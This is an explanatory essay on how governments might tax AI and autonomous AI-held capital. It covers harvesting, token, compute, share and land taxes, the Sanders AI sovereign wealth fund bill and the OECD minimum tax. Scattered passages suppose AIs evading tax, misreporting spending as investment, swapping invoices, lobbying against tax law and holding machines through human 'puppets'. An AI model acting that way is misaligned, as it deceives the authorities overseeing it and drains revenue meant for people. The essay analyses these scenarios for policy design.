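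Korinek and Lockwood discuss sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital mainly as preparations to make while people still own most capital. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, could hold shares in AI companies, or universal basic capital could give the shares to individuals. The shares would earn little if AI disappointed, but if it transformed the economy they would pay out just as wages collapsed. Korinek and Lockwood think this might even delay the point at which most production no longer serves human consumption. One proposal in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* would make large companies transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal holdings to everyone. People could not sell or accumulate these holdings, because ownership would otherwise soon concentrate again.

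A fund also changes what people stand to lose if a government turns against them. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), one of the two economists worried that people who live on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power, while shareholders have ordinary property rights. The difference is real but limited, because a government that can abolish a payment can usually seize a fund too, particularly one it manages itself. Shares that individuals own are harder to take. The interview also raised the practical problem that nobody knows which companies to put in the portfolio.

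### An AI run for human benefit

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a case in which a non-profit body or a government operates the AI for people's benefit. The AI then spends nothing on its own goals, gives people the fraction 1 − *β* of its resources every year, and reinvests the rest.

The fraction is the same 4%, but people receive considerably more over time. From 100 units of capital they get 5 units in the first year instead of 4.8, and the economy grows by 20% a year instead of 15.2%. After fifty years they receive about eight times as much as under the harvesting tax. The whole difference comes from the 4% of output that the autonomous AI spent on itself each year.

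This arrangement needs no tax collector because the AI is designed to hand over the money. It works only if the AI keeps the goals its designers intended and the people who control it do not redirect the money to themselves. The harvesting tax is meant for a world in which AI already has goals its designers did not intend, but it has to assume that such an AI obeys the law.

### If the assumptions fail

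Assuming a constant tax rate is harmless if the AI's utility is the logarithm of its spending. Such an AI ignores future taxes, so a government that could reset the rate every year would choose 4% every time. This is not true for other preferences.

In a model by the economist Kenneth Judd, capital owners save and workers live on wages and government transfers. Straub and Werning proved that the best tax on capital in this model rises over time if the owners' elasticity is below 1, although economists had long read the model as proof that the tax should eventually fall to zero. Owners who expect heavier taxes later save more now to make up for them, and workers benefit from the larger capital stock in the meantime. Eventually the taxes run capital down to the lowest feasible level. If the government has no spending of its own to cover, that level is zero and the tax on wealth approaches 100%.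 If the elasticity is above 1, the best tax falls to zero, though it may take centuries to drop below 1%.

Workers in the model earn wages that depend on the amount of capital, so the result does not carry over exactly to people who earn nothing. It still shows a problem with using discounted welfare to design a policy that must last indefinitely. At a discount rate of 4%, the welfare of people living two centuries from now counts about 0.03% as much as that of people living today. A plan can therefore maximize discounted welfare and still leave those later people with nothing. Making the human share last would take a separate requirement that the capital stock stay above some minimum.

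Perfect collection matters more, and current taxes are far from achieving it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building the harvesting tax on the corporate income tax, which already applies to legal entities that are not human. But that tax lets companies deduct interest and the depreciation of their equipment, so it largely exempts the ordinary return on capital, which the harvesting tax has to reach. In the present AI boom, American pre-tax corporate earnings rose by 30% in a year while taxes on profits collapsed, partly because new rules let firms write off more of their investment, according to Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch*.

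Some AIs might also have no owner to tax. The economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that AI agents can create further agents without any person telling them to. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) takes up this puzzle and predicts that unowned agents will multiply if their income goes untaxed, which would make them another untaxed pocket. People might even disown their AIs to keep using their services tax-free. In the model, a pocket that starts at a thousandth of the total would outgrow the taxed capital in about 170 years at a rate of 4%, and in about 60 years at 11%. People's income would keep rising with the taxed part, but their share of output would fall towards zero.

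Korinek and Lockwood also assume a single government, with no other country to undercut its taxes. Taxing AI is harder for a country that imports its AI services. In the simulation in Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), taxes on companies, robots and computing largely missed the licence fees paid to the AI's foreign owners, and only a levy charged as the money left the country caught them.

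Weinzierl admits confusion about who would control the tax system once humans no longer control the AI, and asks why the AI would "allow" the tax at all. This question can't arise in the model, where the AI only decides how much to spend and cannot hide, lobby or refuse. With a 4% tax, the AI spends 5 units a year on its own goals from 100 units of capital, slightly more than the 4.8 that all of humanity lives on. If the AI used a fifth of its spending to change the tax law, people would have to give up about a fifth of their income to match it.

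Korinek and Lockwood measure human welfare by consumption alone, so none of this lowers welfare by their measure. Someone who cares about relative power, or about being able to outbid machines for land, would want a higher rate than they recommend. A rate of 11% would give people 13.2 units in the first year, about two and a half times what the AI spends on itself, but the AI would still decide how to invest the other 106.8.

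## What could be taxed and how it could be measured

A government must choose what to tax as well as how much, and AI may shrink some tax bases to almost nothing and enlarge others. Korinek and Lockwood would rely on taxing consumption in the first of their two stages, while people are still the main consumers, and on taxing AI-owned capital in the second. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka compare the same taxes by how much each would reduce inequality among people as automation advances. They conclude that once machines can do every essential task, only measures that target capital ownership or capital income keep working well.

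| Tax base | What officials measure | Who pays the money over | Who mostly bears the cost | How income could slip out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Pay | Employers | Workers | Machines replace the workers |
| Human consumption | Sales to households | Sellers | People who spend | Reinvestment, home production, undeclared sales |
| Tokens | Bills for AI use | AI companies | Users of AI | Business exemptions, models that people run themselves |
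| Profits | Sales minus costs | Companies | Shareholders | Deductions, subsidiaries abroad |
| Computing power and robots | Chips, machines or electricity | Owners or power companies | Owners, then buyers of AI services | Nominal owners, disputed definitions |
| Company shares | Number of shares | Companies, in new shares | Existing shareholders | Firms outside the definition |
| Land and natural resources | Value of a site or deposit | Owners | Owners | Low valuations |

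### Wages

Employers know what they pay and can withhold the tax, so governments rely heavily on taxing wages. Direct taxes on labour made up 42% of British tax revenue in 2024/25, and income and payroll taxes made up about 84% of American federal revenue, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. The American figure somewhat overstates the share that comes from work, because it includes income tax on dividends and capital gains.

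This base can fail without anyone hiding anything. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, allowing for people who work less when the tax goes up. Write *L* for the labour share and *ε* for the strength with which working hours respond to take-home pay. The maximum revenue, as a fraction of output, is

*L* / (1 + *εL*).

If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 53% of output, wage taxes can raise at most 42% of output. All American taxes together now raise about 25%. Wage taxes alone could raise that much only if workers received at least 29% of output, and at 29% the tax rate would have to be 87.5%. If workers received 1% of output, wage taxes could raise at most 1%.

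Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law in Geneva, has suggested taxing companies on the salary that a replaced worker would have earned. He borrowed the idea from Switzerland, where homeowners pay tax on the rent they save by living in their own houses. The method might work for a few years, while the replaced worker's salary is still recent. A generation later, nobody would know what a human would earn for a job like supervising ten thousand drones. Officials would also have to distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them, which the economist Spencer Bastani doubts they could do easily.

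Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, reject taxing imaginary salaries and propose a ledger that would record the owner, location, tasks and energy use of each sizeable AI agent or robot. The owner would pay tax on the value the machine added. One way to find that value is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Suppose a nurse and an AI system do work worth $100 together, and neither can do any of it alone. The formula gives each of them $50. If the hospital then lists its patient data as a third essential input, each share falls to $33, although the work hasn't changed. Firms would therefore have an incentive to list more inputs to reduce their tax.

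### What people buy

Sellers already collect taxes on consumption, and Korinek and Lockwood want governments to rely more on these taxes as wages shrink. They estimate that a rate of about 37.5% would replace all current American taxes. A consumption tax with a constant rate falls on existing fortunes as well as on wages. If a 100% sales tax doubles every price, a woman with a million dollars can buy half as much with it, whether she spends it now or in thirty years, so the tax doesn't discourage her from saving. In an economy without wages, a high enough rate could make everyone's consumption almost equal if the government handed out the revenue in equal payments. A 900% rate, for example, would take nine-tenths of the buying power of every fortune.

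Rates like that would encourage people to make things themselves. A household with a capable robot could buy flour, timber and electricity and make its own bread and furniture, leaving only the materials to tax. Korinek and Lockwood propose dropping the uniform rate and taxing more heavily whatever people use alongside the untaxed activity, which here might be the robot.

A consumption tax collects nothing from wealth that is never spent, whatever the rate. If people spent a tenth of output, tax included, and the owners of the machines reinvested the rest, a 100% sales tax would collect a twentieth of output, all of it from people. Such a tax can move money from a rich shareholder to a former teacher, but it cannot slow the growth of wealth that AIs hold and reinvest.

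### The token tax

AI models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on token sales. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills $1 for tokens would owe the government $0.10. The tax would cover only final consumption, so it would exempt AI services that one business sells to another. It would also exempt AI companies with revenue below some threshold, and governments could delay the tax until AI profits were very large.

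The tax revenue would go to the country where the customer is, so countries with no AI industry would collect some too. An AI company can transfer its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and book its profits there, but its customers would still be in Greece or Argentina.

The companies that own the data centres would act as inspectors. An AI company often rents its computers, and the owner can keep its own log of what those computers do. Enforcement would have up to three stages.

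1. The data-centre company compares the tokens that the AI company declares with its own log, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway has taxed oil companies on a similar principle.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors examine how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two stages depend on unsolved problems, so for now every case would need the third, which raises concerns about trade secrets. Tokens are also hard to count. The same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, and a company could report the smallest count. It could also secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. Many models generate tokens while they reason that neither the customer nor the auditor sees. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same sentence,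 so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates for those languages.

Accurate token counts matter less if the tax is a percentage of the customer's bill, because payment records show the bill. They become essential when there is no separate bill for AI, as when a phone company includes an AI assistant in the price of a contract. The inspection scheme is also weaker when the AI company owns its data centres, because Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on the combined firm, which would then be checking itself.

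Open models are another gap because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, without a bill or a cloud provider. For companies that do this, Irwin and colleagues suggest monitoring built into the hardware and an international register of advanced chips.

The exemption for business use limits the tax more than any of these tricks. Korinek and Lockwood support the exemption because taxing the inputs to production makes the whole economy less productive. But under the exemption, a company that replaces its accountants with AI owes no token tax, even though the government loses the payroll tax on the accountants. Revenue would also be modest. If households spent 1% of national income on AI services, a 10% tax would raise 0.1% of national income.

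Growiec and colleagues expect even a token tax to lose its base over time. At first it could reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own the leading AI models. But software is easy to copy and can spread to all existing hardware, which leaves hardware as the scarce input. In their economic model, hardware owners eventually receive nearly all income, and the share earned by software falls to zero. The model assumes that income roughly follows contribution to output. A company with a lasting monopoly on the best AI model could keep charging for it, and the token tax would keep its base as long as the monopoly lasted. The company might still price tokens low and take its profit elsewhere in the business.

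The token tax is still a research proposal. Irwin and colleagues published it in the proceedings of a machine-learning conference, mainly as a list of problems for researchers to solve, and they do not address Korinek and Lockwood's second stage. Transformer reported that Anthropic has also envisaged a tax on tokens sold to end users, and possibly a later tax on computing hardware if AI systems themselves become major consumers.

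### When spending looks like investment

A legislature that extended consumption taxes to AI systems would have to define an AI's consumption. The line between consumption and investment is already blurred for companies, since a firm can buy a jet or a painting and call it a business asset. Tax inspectors deal with this by asking which person enjoyed the purchase, but with an autonomous AI there may be no such person. An AI whose goal was to catalogue every species of beetle would build laboratories and hire survey drones, and its accounts would record this as investment in research. Two AIs could also carry out each other's favourite projects and exchange invoices, so that both reported only trade. Tom Davidson's suggestion of taxing AI wages at more than half has a similar weakness, because an AI could take its pay as a larger project budget.

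The harvesting tax exempts what an AI spends on its own goals, so the AI has the opposite incentive, to report investment as spending. A government can avoid both problems by taxing everything the AI holds before it spends anything. In the example year used for the harvesting tax, a 3.84% tax on all 125 units would raise the same 4.8 units as the 4% tax on 120, and the AI would gain nothing by relabelling.

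The drawback of taxing an AI's holdings is that the tax also falls on the machines that would produce next year's output. Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax an AI's consumption, if officials could recognise it. A tax on holdings also requires a reliable list of what each AI holds, which is harder to compile than a list of sales.

### Profits and rents

Companies already file accounts, so profits are convenient to tax, but a firm that reinvests everything can report almost no profit. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor at Texas A&M University Kingsville, has proposed ending or phasing out the deduction for interest on money that companies borrow to invest in AI or robots. He put the idea to the staff of an American senator, according to Transformer. It would remove one of the tax reliefs that make machines cheaper than workers, but it would not affect a company that financed its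 machines from its own earnings.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax rent, meaning income above the minimum needed to attract an investment, at high rates in both stages. In theory, a cash-flow tax falls only on rent. A firm deducts the full cost of an investment immediately and gets no later deduction for interest. Suppose the tax rate is 25% and investors require a 10% return. A firm that invests 100 saves 25 in tax immediately. If the investment brings in 110 a year later, the firm pays 27.5 in tax, which is worth 25 today when discounted at 10%, so the government gains nothing. If it brings in 150, the firm pays 37.5, worth about 34 today, and the government gains about 9.

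The scheme requires the government to pay firms that owe no tax and so can't use the deduction, which Korinek and Lockwood consider difficult in practice. One firm's 50% return may also be its reward for a gamble that ruined ten others, and taxing that return would then discourage such gambles.

Even a perfect rent tax could not hold the human share of wealth steady. It would recover some of the gains that new AI-run firms do not share with outside investors. But patient savers' wealth grows faster than everyone else's through ordinary returns, which a rent tax exempts by design.

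### Computing power and robots

Korinek and Lockwood would tax chips and robots directly in the second stage of their proposal, provided that autonomous AIs own them. Before then, they would use such taxes only as a fallback, because taxing these productive machines leads companies to build fewer of them.

A tax on computing power could charge for each operation, or single arithmetic step, that a chip performs. Irwin and colleagues object that an improved model might produce the same thousand tokens with half the operations, so its owner would pay half the tax although the model displaced just as much human work. This is a good objection to a tax meant to replace payroll taxes, but it matters less for a tax on wealth, which should follow what the chips are worth. A fixed charge per operation causes a different problem for a wealth tax. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, a charge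 that starts at 1% of the price will be about ten times the price after 15 years. Charging a percentage of the chips' market value avoids this but requires valuing them every year.

It is harder to establish who owns chips than to count them. The same chip can do a hospital's accounts in the morning and run an autonomous AI's projects at night, so an AI could avoid a tax on AI-owned chips by renting chips from people. Growiec and colleagues also mention that an AI might operate through human "puppets", who would own the machines on paper. A tax on all chips, whoever owns them, would prevent both kinds of avoidance, but human-owned businesses would also pay it, and their customers would bear part of the cost.

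Robots are hard to define for tax purposes, since a dishwasher and a welding arm both do work that people used to do. The South Korean policy usually described as the first robot tax concerned a tax credit for investment in automation, not a charge on robots.

Electricity is easier to measure because power companies already meter it. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen (2026) in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that a meter cannot separate AI from other computing. For instance, a search engine answers ordinary queries, which produce data that later trains AI models. A tax on all data-centre electricity would avoid having to separate the two, but it would also fall on film streaming and online banking.

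A government could also charge for permission to build robots and computing power. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries would cap the total production of both, confine AI-run industry to special zones, and auction tradable permits. The proceeds would go to everybody as a "Citizen's Dividend". This works much like a tax on capital, but the owner pays before the machine exists, which makes evasion harder. A cap would also limit growth directly, so it could narrow the growth gap even if the government gave the permits away. However, the economy would lose the output that the unbuilt machines would have produced.

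### Taxes paid in shares

A government could take part ownership of a company instead of taxing its income each year. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, propose that AI companies pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. The tax would reach companies that are losing money, as AI developers often do for years, and organisations exempt from income tax. It would also reach profits earned abroad, because a share is a claim on the whole company. A government could collect it without first settling what the company is worth.

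Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont put the idea into a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. Each covered company would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the total. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and its current owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would also owe the fund a matching share for every share it issued later, including those it gave to employees, so later issues could not dilute the public's half.

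The tax in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations, and the Treasury would adjust that threshold every year as training became more efficient. Companies would have to separate their other businesses from their AI business within 90 days of enactment, according to a summary of the act. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the purchase to the tax authorities. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same.

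A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would vote the public's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. The directors they appointed could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's profits without breaching their legal duties. Whether these powers would give people real control is a separate question from how much money the fund would provide.

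The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a yearly payout of 5% of the fund, about $350 billion, could give every American more than $1,000. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. If the cash came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, since the private owners of the other half of the shares would receive the same amount. Companies that are borrowing and raising money to build data centres don't have $700 billion to spare. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, suggest other sources of cash, such as borrowing against the shares or regularly selling some of them, though sales would shrink the public's stake.

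A thousand dollars a year would not support the former teacher. For the same 5% to pay $20,000, the companies would have to become about twenty times as valuable. Payments would also rise and fall with the market. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a precedent, paid residents $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

Korinek and Lockwood accept the economic argument that a surprise levy on existing wealth cannot discourage investments already made, but they reject such levies in practice because investors will expect more of them and because they look like expropriation. Sanders' plan would give investors a definite reason to expect another levy, since every new AI company would owe half its shares once its sales passed the threshold. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a young company that has a 10% chance of being worth $20 million to him and is otherwise worthless. His expected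 payout is $2 million without the tax and $1 million with it, so he would have no reason to invest. Under a 50% cash-flow tax, the government would also take half of his winnings, but it would have paid half of his stake.

The definition of an AI company may become a bigger weakness as automation spreads. The list covers firms that make AI and robots, but probably not a farm or shipping line that only uses them. In an economy where AI runs everything, firms that use AI might own most of the wealth. An autonomous AI that held assets in its own name would have no shares to hand over, although the law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah expects technology companies to put autonomous systems inside corporate shells to limit their liability.

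The courts could also stop the plan. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, but not for taxes it collects. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares only dilutes existing ones and confiscates nothing, and cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. They acknowledge that no court has decided whether shares are interchangeable enough to count as a means of paying tax.

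Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill had no number when Sanders released the text on 18 June 2026, and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The idea of public stakes in AI companies had wider support. Members of President Trump's administration were already discussing it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Sanders that the public should own part of the industry but that he could not support a 50% stake, according to Fortune (2026). Trump and Altman later indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement. Bearer-Friend and Polcz warn that this could mean non-voting shares, or contracts that a later government could cancel. Among opponents, the American Action Forum argues that government directors would slow innovation, and critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies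 to move abroad.

For now the shareholders are people, so the plan would mostly move wealth from some people to others. It would help protect the human share later, if AIs came to control or own companies in which the public already held half. The fund would then earn the same return on those companies as the AI owners, and it would fall behind them only because of what people chose to spend.

### Land and energy

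Land is attractive to tax because it cannot be moved and its supply is fixed. The owner bears the tax, because he cannot reduce the supply and a buyer will pay less for a taxed plot. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other resources in fixed supply, including radio frequencies, satellite orbits and deposits of rare minerals. Assessors have to separate the value of a site from that of the buildings on it, which is often difficult. Energy is less suitable to tax than land, because people can build more solar panels and a heavy tax would discourage them from doing so.

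A tax on natural resources cannot raise more than the income those resources earn. If they earn about 5% of all income, as Trammell estimates, a 100% tax on that income would raise at most about a fifth of what American taxes raise now.

The limit could rise a great deal if machines multiplied and land and energy did not. How fast it rises depends on how easily firms can use machines in place of resources. If firms use 1% less of resources relative to machines whenever resources become 1% more expensive relative to machines, resources' share of income stays at 5% however large the economy becomes. Korinek and Lockwood's model of fixed factors also keeps this share constant. If firms cut back by only 0.5%, the share climbs, reaching half of all income once the stock of machines has grown nineteenfold relative to resources. At the 15.2% yearly growth of the harvesting example, that would take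 about 21 years. Nobody knows which case applies, since AI could find ways to save land and energy as quickly as it builds factories.

A flat tax on all land would also fall on people, since it would apply to a family's home as well as an AI's factory site. Legislators could exempt a plot of ordinary size for each person, which would leave most of the revenue intact if AI-run companies and rich landlords held most of the valuable land. Companies could still build their next factory or data centre in a country with cheaper land.

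## Competition between states that tax AI

A country that chooses the right tax base, measures it honestly and sets a sensible rate could still lose revenue if owners build their next factories where taxes are lower. Trammell and Patel point out that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. They think this is probably the main reason governments tax capital income more lightly than wages, and they expect full automation to make capital even more mobile.

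### Why automation makes capital easier to move

Owners rarely ship a factory abroad. They put new investment in another country and let the old equipment wear out, so the speed at which capital moves depends on how fast they add to it and replace it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and from then on the investor puts every new machine in the other. The low-tax country holds twice as much as the high-tax one once the investor's total capital has grown by half. If he reinvests everything and earns a return of *r* a year, that takes

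ln(1.5) / *r*

years, which is about 8 years at a return of 5% and about five months at 100%.

Depreciation shortens the wait, because investors can also put the replacements for worn-out machines abroad. If capital loses a fraction *δ* of its value each year, and *r* is the return after making up that loss, the wait falls to ln(1.5)/(*r* + *δ*). The old rule of thumb for depreciation was 5% to 10% a year. At the 30% that Albrecht assumes for AI hardware, even an investor earning 5% would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after 14 months.

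| Return after depreciation | Depreciation | Time until the low-tax country holds twice as much | Time until a haven with 0.1% of the world's capital holds half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 8 years | 14 years |
| 5% | 30% | 14 months | 2 years |
| 15% | 10% | 19 months | 2 years 9 months |
| 100% | none | 5 months | 8 months |

These times hold only if every owner moves and the new country can build as fast as the money arrives. Today a country usually can't build that fast, partly because it lacks skilled workers. Trammell and Patel expect robots to remove this obstacle, so that factories could go to the emptiest and least educated parts of the world until natural resources ran short. This is already partly visible in the Gulf states, where American firms are building data centres because of the oil rather than the local workforce.

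New technology may also let owners put large amounts of productive capital in international waters or in space, which no country governs. Ships and satellites are registered in particular countries, but shipping companies have long chosen where to register partly for the low taxes.

Suppose a country with half of all AI-held capital taxes it at 5% a year. If every country charged that rate and the growth gap were 10 points, the tax would hold the human share of wealth at 50%. But if all new investment goes elsewhere and total AI-held capital grows by 15% a year, the country has about 12% of that capital after ten years and 3% after twenty, even if its old machines never wear out. Its tax then averages 0.15% across all AI-held capital, which can support a human share of only 1.5%. The country's revenue would stay the same over those twenty years, while AI-held capital grew sixteenfold.

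Owners will move their AI systems elsewhere only if the tax costs them more than the location is worth. A state can therefore charge some extra tax on a data centre near cheap hydroelectric power or a warehouse close to its customers. Rich countries have also long had the advantage of skilled workers, but automation would remove it.

### A tax haven with its own factories

Governments can punish tax havens today with little harm to themselves. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel argue that such threats work because a haven's small population keeps its economy small. A haven with fully automated factories would not have this limit. Its economy might outgrow the rest of the world's combined, and countries that wanted to punish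 it would then have to fear its economic or military power.

A haven could reach that point much sooner than the untaxed pocket of AI wealth described earlier, because the pocket grew only by reinvesting its own profits, while the haven would also receive everyone else's new investment.

For the claim about outgrowing the world, Trammell and Patel rely on Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which gives some reasons to doubt that a small haven could do it. In Davidson's account, larger economies grow faster once AI does all the work, so a leader pulls ahead. But the leader has to start with more than half of world output, since the other countries could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. It also has to stop them from copying its technology, which he thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort. And no country makes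 everything it needs. Making advanced chips alone involves firms in many countries, and a small haven that lost its foreign suppliers would probably suffer far more than a large economy. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay thinks that even a small nation could succeed, but only with a head start of months or years in building superintelligence, and only if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

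Davidson's threshold applies to a country that grows on its own output, whereas a tax haven would grow on money from other countries, so the threshold is less reassuring than it looks. The haven would be vulnerable while it depended on foreign chips, but other governments would have to use that leverage early. They would have more than a decade if the return were 5%, and only months if it were 100%.

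The position of states that tax AI also depends on who owns the capital in a tax haven. If people own it, the countries where they live can tax them on what they hold abroad, as the United States does with its citizens. An autonomous AI that owned the capital would lack the family and local ties that keep many people in place, so it could leave the high-tax country along with its capital.

### What the global minimum tax has achieved

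Governments have already tried to limit this kind of competition over ordinary companies. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax in negotiations hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Under the agreement, known as Pillar Two, a multinational with yearly revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on its profits wherever it operates.

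Under the 15% global minimum tax, a company that earns $100 million in a country that charges it 6% pays $6 million there and still owes a "top-up" of $9 million. According to Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), the low-tax country may collect the top-up first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and failing that, other countries where the group does business. A government that keeps its rate below 15% therefore gives money to other treasuries and gains little in return. Israel, where many multinationals have paid between 6% and 12%, has adopted its own top-up tax to keep the revenue at home, according to Globes' *Finance C'ttee deadlock endangers Israel's status as R&D hub* (2026). However, opposition lawmakers held up the regulations in a dispute over tax relief for charitable donations.

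This design works well on small countries but has worked less well on the United States. On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared that the global deal had "no force or effect in the United States". Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax on the U.S. income of investors from countries that applied the top-up to American companies, and dropped it once France and Germany gave way in June 2025. In January 2026 all 147 members of the OECD's tax forum accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement. Other countries may no longer top up an American group's tax on profits it makes outside their borders, but they can still collect a domestic top-up on profits it makes within them.

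The United States has its own 14% minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits, but it applies to a worldwide average. A company that earns $100 million in a country with no tax and $100 million in a country that charges 28% pays 14% on average, so it owes roughly nothing more at home. Under the original global rules it would have owed $15 million on the untaxed profits. Bruegel notes that 46 jurisdictions, including most of the low-tax ones, have adopted domestic top-ups, which closes much of this gap. Ireland's new finance bill gives American groups the exemption but keeps the domestic tax on them, according to The Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). Hoekstra (2026), answering for the European Commission, expected the arrangement to prevent a race to the bottom. Bloomberg Tax's *Minimum Tax Rules Hobble Europeans, EU Parliament Report Warns* (2026) describes a draft report for the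 European Parliament, which found that the arrangement disadvantages European companies. A tax campaigner quoted in International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* said that the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax.

The January package also loosened the rules on tax breaks, which matters more for automated industry than the American exemption does. Governments may now grant incentives tied to real activity, up to 5.5% of a company's payroll or depreciation in the country, without triggering a top-up tax. Suppose a $10 billion data centre makes $1 billion a year in profit and its owner writes it off over five years. The minimum tax on the profit would be $150 million a year. Yearly depreciation is $2 billion, so the government could hand back up to $110 million. The limit is therefore generous to capital that wears out fast and needs no workers. Bruegel regrets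 that nobody has assessed how much tax competition the change will bring back.

The minimum tax has raised money. OECD (2026) estimates that it will eventually cut profit shifting, the practice of booking profits in low-tax countries, by 22.6% to 44.6% and raise corporate tax revenue worldwide by 3.2% to 5.4% a year. A separate study of 2024, the tax's first year, compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. Those above the threshold had higher tax rates but no significant loss of investment or jobs. The study put the extra revenue at €79 billion to €109 billion, according to a Reuters report by Leigh Thomas. That is encouraging, but a company barely above the threshold is a poor guide to a company as large as Microsoft, one year is a short time for factories to move, and the figures predate the American exemption. Cato Institute's *Global Minimum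 Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* contrasts the results with much higher early forecasts.

Corporate tax rates have also stopped falling. After a long decline, the average official rate has stayed around 21.2% since 2020, according to the OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026). The agreement probably helps keep it there, although the decline stopped a year before governments signed.

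States still compete with a minimum corporate tax in place. The Journal's *Ireland faces a new corporate tax threat* reports that Apple and Microsoft each booked about 90% of their 2025 EU corporate income tax in Ireland. Ireland's corporate tax receipts began to rise sharply around 2015, when an international crackdown on zero-tax havens led companies to look for a more reputable location. The minimum tax is now bringing Ireland more revenue, with €5 billion expected in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). France's finance minister has asked Ireland to share its corporate tax revenue, and Ireland has refused.

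### A higher rate for the largest companies

The Windfall Trust, which works on spreading the economic gains from AI, wants to build on these agreements. Its paper *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes that international rules set the top rate of corporate tax and that each country decide its own rates for smaller firms. An AI company with $100 billion in profits might pay more than 30%, and a family business 20%. No country could do this alone, because its largest companies would move their profits abroad.

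One part of the plan would raise the global minimum tax from 15% to perhaps 25%, which the Trust guesses would bring in at least $400 billion a year. The other would shift some taxing rights to the countries where customers are. Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there. Governments had already drafted rules, known as Pillar One, that would let customers' countries tax a quarter of a company's profits above a 10% margin. The Trust would raise that share to between 30% and 50%.

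For example, a company with $100 billion in sales and $40 billion in profit has $30 billion above the margin. The draft rules would let the countries where its customers are tax a quarter of that, or $7.5 billion. France, with a tenth of the sales, could tax $750 million of profit. If the fraction were a half, France could tax $1.5 billion. The company would pay about the same total tax, but a country without an AI industry would get more of it.

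The Trust acknowledges that companies would split up to stay in lower tax brackets, and that its rates look unrealistic when the United States has rejected a 15% rate. It suggests that a crisis might make them realistic, as the pandemic did for cash payments to citizens.

These rates are higher than they sound when compared with those needed to maintain a human share of wealth. If AI-held wealth grows by 15% a year, a 25% tax on all gains would take 3.75% of that wealth annually. If human-held wealth grows 10 points more slowly, the tax could support a human share of 37.5%, provided that people received the money and invested it. A 15% rate could support 22.5% under the same conditions. But because a firm can shrink its reported profits by reinvesting, a progressive global tax would do more to spread the profits of human-owned AI companies between countries than to restrain an AI that reinvests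 its earnings.

### What could hold an agreement together

A country that taxes AI services where people buy them can charge the same tax wherever the data centre is, and customers are harder to move than factories. This is also the appeal of the token tax. Companies would have to pay or lose the market. So far governments have failed to agree on this approach. Pillar One has stalled because of American objections, Bruegel doubts that the US will ever accept a multilateral version, and Trump has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services on their own. Members of the OECD's forum have nevertheless asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

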